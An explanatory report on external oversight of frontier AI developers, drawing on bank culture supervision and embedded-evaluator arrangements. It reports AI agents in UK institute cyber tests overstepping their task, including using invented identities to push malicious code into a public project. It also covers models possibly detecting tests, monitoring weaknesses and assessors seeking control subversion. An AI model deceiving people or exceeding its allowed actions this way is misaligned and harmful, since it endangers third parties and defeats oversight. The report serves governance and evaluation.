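Maynard then asked about the quality of the tests. Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a "compressed testing window". Narayan, the minister, disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents published with them, and offered the committee more detail. They could both be right, because the institute may have tested every model without having enough time for each. Narayan also called the country's access to the models "very tenuous" and attributed it to the institute's expertise rather than to any law.

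The UK has had deeper access than the published agreements suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). This is the closest the public record comes to the fourth measure, but it doesn't cover how Anthropic's own staff use the models.

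On 1 September, eight weeks after the minister's evidence, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although American organisations had received it for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the Financial Times' reporting, describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office answered that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's request for an explanation. One possible reason is that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at all. However, Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, in a similar way and still let the institute test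 it.

More of an explanation emerged on 25 September, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had reportedly withheld a second model within a month, and Kelly wrote that OpenAI might do the same. On 12 October Narayan said the institute would keep its pre-release access after all (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

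The interruption, which lasted about six weeks, showed that access depends on more than the developers' goodwill. Both companies might have been happy to continue, but their own government could still ask them to stop, and a contract with the British state would not have prevented it from asking. A British official recording missed models should therefore note who blocked access to each one, because a reluctant company requires a different remedy from a foreign government.

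Outsiders can check little about how dependable the access has been. The UK institute began testing in November 2023 and published its first analysis of the trends it had seen, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two years later. For individual models, the public depends mostly on what developers choose to include in their own documents and on leaks to newspapers.

### The UK institute's tests of July 2026

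One set of tests is public in unusual detail because it went wrong. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

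On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. Their review found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

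Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or about 8%, but the models differed greatly. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Both of Sol's actions occurred in the same run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 0.40 |
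| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 0.16 |

If the runs were independent, the usual statistical margin would put the underlying rate on this task between about 11% and 35% for Mythos 5, and between about 0.5% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ranges barely overlap, so the difference is probably real, but the true margins are wider because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, far too few to rule out similar behavior in any of them.

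The institute's own mistakes also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. If those runs were more common for one model than another, the comparison would be skewed. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The 8% figure applies to one particular combination of models, filters, prompts and supervision, which differs from how customers use these products.

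Despite those limits, the test showed that Mythos 5, given a hard task and few restraints, sometimes tried to deceive real people without being instructed to. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. Ticong reported that in a simulation Anthropic ran later, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. These percentages come from a different test, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 21%. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but not on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested.

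The institute had deep access when it made these findings. The developers let it switch off their filters, and its staff could probably read at least some of an agent's reasoning, since they could describe what the agent had considered doing as well as what it did. The timing was less impressive, because the institute learned about this behaviour after some customers already had Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had been available to a small group of trusted partners since before the tests, with safeguards already lifted for work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

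The institute can learn almost nothing about Anthropic as a company from these figures. Anthropic's staff may have tested hard for this sort of behaviour before the release and missed it, or they may have seen it, reported it to a manager and lost the argument about delaying the launch. A rate of 21% is compatible with both, and a supervisor would respond to them very differently. Running the challenge another thousand times would make the 21% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the two happened. For that, the institute would need the company's pre-launch test results, the record of who approved the launch, and private conversations with the people who did the work.

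## Extending an agreement from models to governance and culture

The UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 could not show how Anthropic had decided to launch the model. Bank supervisors investigate how firms make such decisions through culture supervision, in which they examine how leadership, incentives, group behaviour and people's willingness to speak up affect a firm's risks. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has run the best-known programme since about 2011. An AI safety institute could copy most of DNB's methods, but a developer would have to agree to almost every step.

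DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), a handbook for supervisors in other countries, traces the programme to the 2008 financial crisis. DNB thought that governance structures had often been adequate but that boards and managers had behaved badly within them. Several banks later paid large fines because employees had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Rabobank called its own offenders rotten apples, but DNB thought the leadership, strategy and incentives around those employees deserved attention too.

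DNB compares a firm's culture to an iceberg. Behaviour, such as how people make decisions and talk to each other, is visible above the water. Group dynamics, such as a feud between two factions on a board, lie below it, and the beliefs that everybody takes for granted lie deeper still. DNB looks for patterns that create risk, such as a chief executive whom nobody contradicts, rather than prescribing an ideal culture. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is careful not to dwell too much on culture itself. "Ultimately, this is about behaviors, and governance affects behaviors," he said in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*. Behaviour is a sensible starting point for an institute staffed largely by engineers, who will accept that decisions can be inspected even if they doubt that culture can.

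### A Dutch review from start to finish

Many reviews start because supervisors are worried about a particular firm. In one case, they had fined a midsize institution for integrity violations and pressed it to give risk management a clearer position, to little effect. They then asked DNB's culture specialists to find out why people there kept behaving as they did. At other times DNB chooses a theme, such as how boards make decisions, and examines it at several firms at once.

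The reviewers read about the firm's business, committees, incentives and staff surveys, then choose a central question and one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and study how the firm reached it. To answer a question about last year's merger, a manager has to remember who objected and what happened next, whereas a general question about culture might draw a recital of the company's values. Before the main work begins, the reviewers meet the management board in person and admit that it is awkward to ask for openness from people who cannot refuse the visit.

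Board members then fill in a questionnaire about their own leadership and decisions. Some have referred DNB to their CVs instead or replied that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on an answer. A survey of employees at every level can show whether they share the board's view of itself.

Reviewers rely mainly on interviews with members of the management and supervisory boards, other staff, and sometimes the people responsible for risk and compliance. They work from a prepared list of themes but follow up on whatever seems important, and they ask for stories about particular events. On one board, members kept using the word "respect". Reviewers asked each of them what it meant and concluded that the members were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise each other plainly.

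Late in the review, two reviewers usually sit in on a board meeting. They watch who speaks, for how long, whom the chair calls on, and how much room the discussion leaves for different views, and pay little attention to the subject itself. One meeting would be poor evidence by itself, so DNB uses it to check what the other methods suggested.

Each reviewer first sorts the evidence alone, and the team then tries to explain it. The team might suggest, for example, that a board approves risky acquisitions because the chief executive always speaks first and the finance director has stopped objecting. It accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. Colleagues who took no part in the review, including some from the other Dutch financial supervisor, challenge the reasoning both before and after the team reaches a conclusion.

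DNB classes the result as green, orange or red. It prefers to deliver findings in conversation, because it believes that people seldom change their habits after reading a report. If a board cannot recognise its own risky behaviour, DNB classes the result as red, turns to formal action and demands quick changes. It then monitors what the firm does and whether behaviour has changed.

### The review of five Irish banks

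In October 2017 Ireland's finance minister asked the country's central bank to report on culture in the retail banks, after an investigation into how the banks had treated customers with tracker mortgages. The banks had paid those customers more than €557 million by mid-June 2018. DNB's staff helped with the review, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) records in unusual detail how much work the review took.

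| Activity | Five banks together | Average per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | About 1,400 hours | 280 hours |
| Decisions followed | About 10 | 2 |
| Staff surveys | More than 500 | 100 |
| Interviews | 75, lasting 112 hours | 15, lasting 22 hours |
| Executive meetings observed | 10, lasting over 30 hours | 2, lasting 6 hours |

At least two reviewers attended every interview and meeting, so each bank took roughly 340 hours of staff time, or nine weeks' work for one person, before anybody analysed the transcripts, some of which were 45 pages long. An institute could spare the staff to do this for a handful of developers.

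The team chose decisions that were recent, affected several parts of the bank, and set customers' interests against profit. It did not assess whether the bank had decided correctly. Several executive committees were "firefighting", dealing with urgent problems and leaving little time to plan. Many senior managers passed operational matters up to the executives, who then had even less time. The reviewers also worried that banks were too optimistic about changing their culture because they had already survived the financial crisis. An AI company that releases a major model every few months could easily have similar habits.

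The central bank published only patterns across the five banks, because Irish law limits what it may disclose about any one firm. It required each bank to submit a plan for correcting its own problems. It also asked for new legal powers, including some that would make it easier to pursue individual executives. The review diagnosed problems but had no comparison group or later measurement, so it cannot show whether the banks improved.

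### Evidence that reviews change anything

By 2015 DNB had carried out more than 50 examinations. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture, and in several cases board members lost their jobs. A consultancy interviewed board members of nine institutions, along with experts and officials, and reported positive reactions. However, DNB published only its own summary of that evaluation in the handbook.

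DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015. Most of the banks had tried to improve their decision-making, but at about half, internal control functions such as risk management were still not sufficiently involved, partly because boards consulted them too late to challenge anything. One bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders gave close attention only to commercial successes, so employees concluded that these mattered more. An AI developer could make the same mistake by celebrating its launches without acknowledging when staff rightly delayed one.

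DNB was judging its own programme, and it acknowledged that public expectations had also pushed banks to change. The best independent study, *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), draws on interviews with 25 people: DNB's culture staff, executives at supervised firms, and the lawyers and consultants who advise such firms. Opinions varied widely. One banker found it useful to have an unflattering leadership style pointed out, while another could not imagine any such programme working. The researchers concluded that the response had been generally positive but the tangible effect remained unproven. They also doubted that the method would work as well in larger banking systems, because its reception may depend on Dutch business culture. On this evidence, an institute should rely on the method more to find problems than to fix them.

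### What a developer would have to allow

DNB's authority comes from a general rule in article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires a bank to organise itself so that its operations are controlled and sound. DNB treats behaviour and culture as part of that requirement. It has no specific rule against, say, a domineering chief executive. A consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB could only point out the danger and start to apply pressure. The law gives reviewers access to the bank, but what they learn depends largely on trust.

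An institute would need the developer's consent for both. The table shows what DNB relies on at each step and what a developer would have to accept.

| Step | What DNB relies on | What a developer would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a theme and a decision | Legal mandate, though it sometimes agrees the focus with the bank | The institute's own choice of a recent release decision |
| Reading documents | Legal mandate | Launch plans, internal test results, committee minutes, approval records, bonus criteria |
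| Surveying staff | Mandate to ask; persuasion for honest answers | Questions straight to staff, with no company access to individual replies |
| Interviewing | Mandate to ask; persuasion for honest answers | Private interviews with people the institute picks, and protection for them |
| Observing a meeting | Mandate, plus the board's willingness to behave normally | Seats at the safety committee |
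| Forming a judgement | Its own expertise and colleagues' challenge | Reviewers with behavioural training; no company veto over conclusions |
| Feeding back | Persuasion, with formal action in the worst cases | A meeting with the board and a written reply |
| Checking for change | Legal mandate | A return visit with new documents and interviews |

Interviews require the most from a company. Employees normally owe their employer a duty of confidentiality, so the company has to waive it for the interviews. It also has to promise not to penalize anyone for taking part. That promise is hard to enforce, because a tester who misses a promotion eight months later can rarely prove why. The institute can reduce the risk by interviewing more people than it needs, holding the interviews away from the office, and never attributing remarks to individuals. Even then, if only four people at the company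 test models for biological risks, a quotation about those tests may identify the speaker. The reviewers should leave such quotations out and look for a document that shows the same thing.

A safety committee, the group of senior people who decide whether a model is ready for release, may have good reasons to object to observers. Its members discuss unreleased products, and they may fear that they would speak less freely with an official in the room. The institute can address the first concern by applying the same confidentiality rules it uses for unreleased models. The second is harder to address, and the institute should probably ask to attend regularly so that members get used to its presence.

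The institute would also need different staff. DNB started with four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers. According to FINSIA, an Australian professional body for the finance industry, a team of 13 had completed about 100 assessments after eight years, or roughly one per expert per year if the team's size was constant. Some Dutch bankers complained that the reviewers were too junior, and one person said older directors were annoyed to find a 32-year-old checking on them. At an AI company, reviewers' age may matter less but their technical credibility will matter more, so a psychologist should work alongside somebody who has evaluated models.

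A nervous developer could begin with a staff survey, which would need no access to documents or meetings. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* distinguishes intensive on-site reviews from off-site work such as industry-wide surveys and self-assessments. Poor survey results would give the institute a specific reason to ask for more access.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

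Sixteen technology companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed further organisations by February 2025. The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits signatories to develop and continuously review "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to keep their other safety commitments.

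An institute could test this promise by asking who at the company has the authority to stop a launch, whether that person has ever used it, and how many staff and how much computing power the safety teams requested and received. The companies did not define "sufficient" resources, so each decides for itself whether it has provided them. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that they also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments. Nobody gave a safety institute the task of verifying any of this, so a company could publish a chart of its committees and say it had complied even if those committees never met.

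In a response on AI and cyber security, the UK government said that future legislation would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the institute's role. But in July 2026, the institute's access was still not based on any law.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The Seoul commitments partly meet the first condition. An access agreement could go much further towards meeting it, and could meet the second by obliging directors to answer the institute's questions. It could meet the third only if the company accepted the consequences in advance.

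Asking for this would be partly in line with what developers have said they want. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies it covered stated in their policies that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. An institute can reasonably present a culture review as a way for them to do so.

### A release decision under deadline pressure

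Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 10 March. On 3 March a competitor announces a similar product. On 5 March the developer's testers ask for two more weeks because the model has taken unauthorised actions in some test runs. On 7 March the safety committee approves the original date and orders extra monitoring. The institute, which tested only the model's cyber capabilities and found nothing unusual, later chooses the committee's decision for review.

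At least three explanations would fit these dates. The committee may have considered the request carefully and had good reasons to refuse it. The request may have reached the committee late or in a softened form. The members may have understood the request but assumed that nobody could move the date. The launch might have been equally safe whichever explanation is right, but the company would need to correct something different in each case.

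The reviewers would ask for:

- every version of the launch calendar, to see when the date became fixed;
- the test results with their dates, including the runs that went wrong;
- the testers' request as they first wrote it, and the version the committee received;
- the committee's minutes, a list of those present and the name of the person who approved the launch;
- the bonus criteria of the people who took part in the decision;
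- earlier requests for a delay, and what happened to them.

The reviewers would then interview the tester who wrote the request, the manager who passed it on, the head of the product and a committee member who said little. If the tester had called the behaviour serious and the committee's version called it an unusual case, the reviewers would ask why the wording changed. If the last six requests for a delay had all failed, making a seventh may have taken courage, and others may have stopped asking. If the committee had postponed two earlier launches and its minutes recorded a real argument about this one, the reviewers should be willing to conclude that the committee works.

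The three published British memoranda are not binding, so the company could lawfully refuse to provide even the first item on the list. It might well share its test results out of goodwill, since it is used to discussing them with the institute, but refuse to share the minutes.

A binding contract would move that point but not eliminate it. If the contract listed the minutes, the company would breach it by withholding them. The company could normally still withhold its lawyers' confidential advice and papers it had promised another party not to share. It could also refuse to provide anything the contract left out, such as private messages between two executives on the day of the competitor's announcement, which might be the best evidence of pressure. Individual employees could decline to talk, because their employer cannot consent on their behalf. The reviewers would have to record what they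 did not see and limit their conclusion accordingly.

### Minimum clauses for an access agreement

The following clauses would add governance to an agreement that covers only models. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, loosely based on the Irish review.

1. Scope. The institute may review how the company decides to release a model or use it internally, including the part that its board, incentives and working culture play in those decisions.
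2. Choice of decision. Each year the institute will choose up to two decisions that the company made in the previous 12 months.
3. Documents. The company will provide the plans, test results, minutes, approval records and bonus criteria relevant to each decision within ten working days. If it withholds a document, it will identify the document and give the reason.
4. Interviews and surveys. The institute may survey staff and privately interview up to 20 people of its choice. No manager or company lawyer will attend, and the company will not ask what anyone said.
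5. Protection. The company releases staff from their duty of confidentiality for these conversations and will not penalise anyone for taking part or for refusing. The institute will not reveal who said what.
6. Observation. Two reviewers may attend at least two meetings of the committee that approves releases. The institute will choose the dates.
7. Findings. The board will meet the reviewers and answer each finding in writing within 30 days. The institute may return within a year to check what has changed.
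8. Confidentiality and publication. The institute will use what it learns only for the review and will protect trade secrets. It may publish the fact that a review took place and list the kinds of request that the company refused.
9. Legal force. Clauses 1 to 8 are binding for two years. The company may not end them early because of a finding.

Companies will probably resist clauses 4 and 8 most. If an institute has to give something up, it could accept fewer interviews or a longer deadline for documents. It should not let the company choose the interviewees, because a company can easily find 15 contented employees. The institute should also try to keep the second sentence of clause 3, so that the reviewers know what the company has withheld.

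### Candour, rehearsal and the problem of who volunteers

People who favour consent argue that a firm is more honest with visitors it has invited than with inspectors. Some Dutch evidence supports this. Senior bankers in the Netherlands must pass a "fit and proper" test of their competence and integrity, and one told Conley and colleagues that every meeting with DNB felt like part of it. DNB's staff denied any direct connection between the test and the culture reviews, but many bankers believed in one, which gave them good reason to be guarded. A safety institute cannot end anyone's career in this way, so executives may find it easier to admit to it that a launch was rushed.

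The Irish banks also showed that voluntary exercises can produce unflattering results. They founded the Irish Banking Culture Board, which commissioned an independent and confidential survey of their staff in October 2018. Marion Kelly, presenting the results for the board, said the five banks had almost 25,000 staff. In the board's *IBCB Employee Survey 2018*, 91% of staff said their colleagues acted honestly and ethically, but almost 15% had seen unethical behaviour rewarded, and one in five said it was hard to advance without bending their ethical standards. The banks were under pressure, since the central bank had published its own review and asked for new powers three months before the survey.

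The fear that makes bankers guarded with reviewers may also push them to make changes. A lawyer who advises bank boards thought much less would have changed without the belief that a bad review could affect the fit and proper test. An institute that gives up this threat might learn more from executives but bring about less change. Employees below the top mostly fear their own managers, so a worried tester cares less about whether the company invited the reviewers or the law required the review than about whether anyone can trace a remark back to the person who made it.

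Critics of consent expect companies to rehearse for observers, and some bankers have described this happening. One chief executive said that board members "acted weird" in front of DNB's observers, and that the board settled its disagreements beforehand in case the observers misread them. A consultant said that clients postponed sensitive topics until DNB had left. Other bankers said they forgot about the observers within minutes. DNB's supervision was compulsory, so a statute would not prevent this behavior. Reviewers can compare the meeting they watched with the minutes of earlier ones, and ask junior staff whether it was typical. Consent makes the problem worse mainly when it lets the company choose the date and the witnesses, which clauses 4 and 6 are meant to prevent.

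No clause can help with a company that refuses to sign. Imagine 20 companies, ten of which have serious problems with their culture. If eight of the healthy companies and three of the troubled ones agree to a review, a perfectly accurate institute will find serious problems at three of the 11 companies it reviews, or 27%, when the true figure for all 20 is 50%. It will also miss seven of the ten companies that most needed a review. DNB, by contrast, mostly examines firms it is already worried about. Research on DNB's programme may also be biased by who agreed to take part, because several bankers declined to speak to Conley and colleagues, who could not rule out that these bankers had the worst experiences.

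An institute can weaken this effect by offering every developer the same clauses at the same time, preferably when none of them is in trouble, and publishing the names of those that sign. A company that has already committed to two years cannot easily withdraw when its culture deteriorates. The institute should still be careful in interpreting a refusal, because outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has something to hide or doubts that a government body can keep its secrets.

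## Embedded assessors and hired auditors as a standing presence

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic took in its first in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements for a more limited version in November. These arrangements are closer to bank supervision, where examiners stay all year, than to a culture review, where outsiders spend a few weeks at a company. In December six companies gave the White House dates by which they would hire external auditors. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI come from private organisations, and neither the British nor the American institute has announced stationing anyone at a developer.

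Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasons for placing assessors inside AI developers. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while only the developer's staff are using a model. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, wanted to do this kind of work itself, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

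### METR inside Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) and cited banking as a precedent. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given assessors from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to its internal systems on terms close to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限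 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR had worked up to this in stages. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports the results. In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

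Anthropic has a second, more commercial arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

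Gyges does not believe that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties deserve attention, but they have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in print. The point about revocation is harder to answer. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it could not continue the assessment.

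### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 2026 is a good test of what an outsider gains from reading a developer's confidential papers. It concerns one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic argued there in eight numbered claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It said that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of any resulting harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

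Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They agreed to the terms before METR had embedded access, and those terms were worse because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusion in response to the company's comments.

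Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low should still make a supervisor uncomfortable, because it depends mainly on limitations that developers are working to remove.

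Anthropic had left some examples out of the published report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An institute that relied on the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

The review is a limited precedent. The reviewers were not embedded, so it cannot show what embedded staff would find. The absence of redactions is only mildly reassuring, because if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, outsiders might never have heard of it. The review's scope was also narrow. The Next Web thought the report's most serious disclosure was in a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations with the models. Someone who worked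 in the building all year and could choose what to examine ought to find a lapse like that much sooner.

METR had much more to work with for its next assessment, published on 5 November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An outsider's judgment is useful here because a developer's own staff have a strong incentive to read a borderline result the other way.

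Readers could check less of it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep rival developers from benefiting. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

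### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI delivered something smaller. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each on a different subject.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)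 thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in detail. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined, a right that any institute without legal powers should want. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each team member.

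OpenAI has more control over what the public learns. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before publication when it set out its principles for assessors in September. A delay is reasonable where a finding would help an attacker, as long as someone other than OpenAI can decide when it ends.

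The restrictions on talking to employees matter most for supervising governance or culture. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer is unlikely to speak on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

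OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may well do so, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access. But for now Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and the subjects OpenAI has chosen do not include how its executives respond to warnings. Those responses would be worth examining. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them.

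Access of this kind can also depend on a few friendly people. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack. OpenAI later fired Korbak and two other employees who had worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Going beyond individual arrangements, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a joint accord reached with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's four points cover controls to monitor models' capabilities and behaviour, staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement.

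In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies set dates for their pledges. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

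Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards, which the company itself writes. The company could set itself an easy standard, pass the audit, and still keep its promise to the White House.

The published commitments also do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, who receives the report, or what happens if the report is bad. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as a way of meeting the accord, so a six-week pilot might count. METR might not want to be called an auditor. It once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* refers to AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators. An institute could ask every auditor to meet this standard, but that would not establish how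 safe a developer has to be.

The accord and the institutes' access agreements cover different companies, so neither can give officials a complete picture of the industry. Microsoft lets both institutes test its models but has not promised the White House an auditor, while Meta and Nvidia have promised one but have no announced agreement with the American institute.

### The assessors compared with resident bank examiners

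Five questions separate the job of a resident examiner, who works on a single bank, from what the developers have set up.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The supervisor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four and approves Transluce's staff | Each company |
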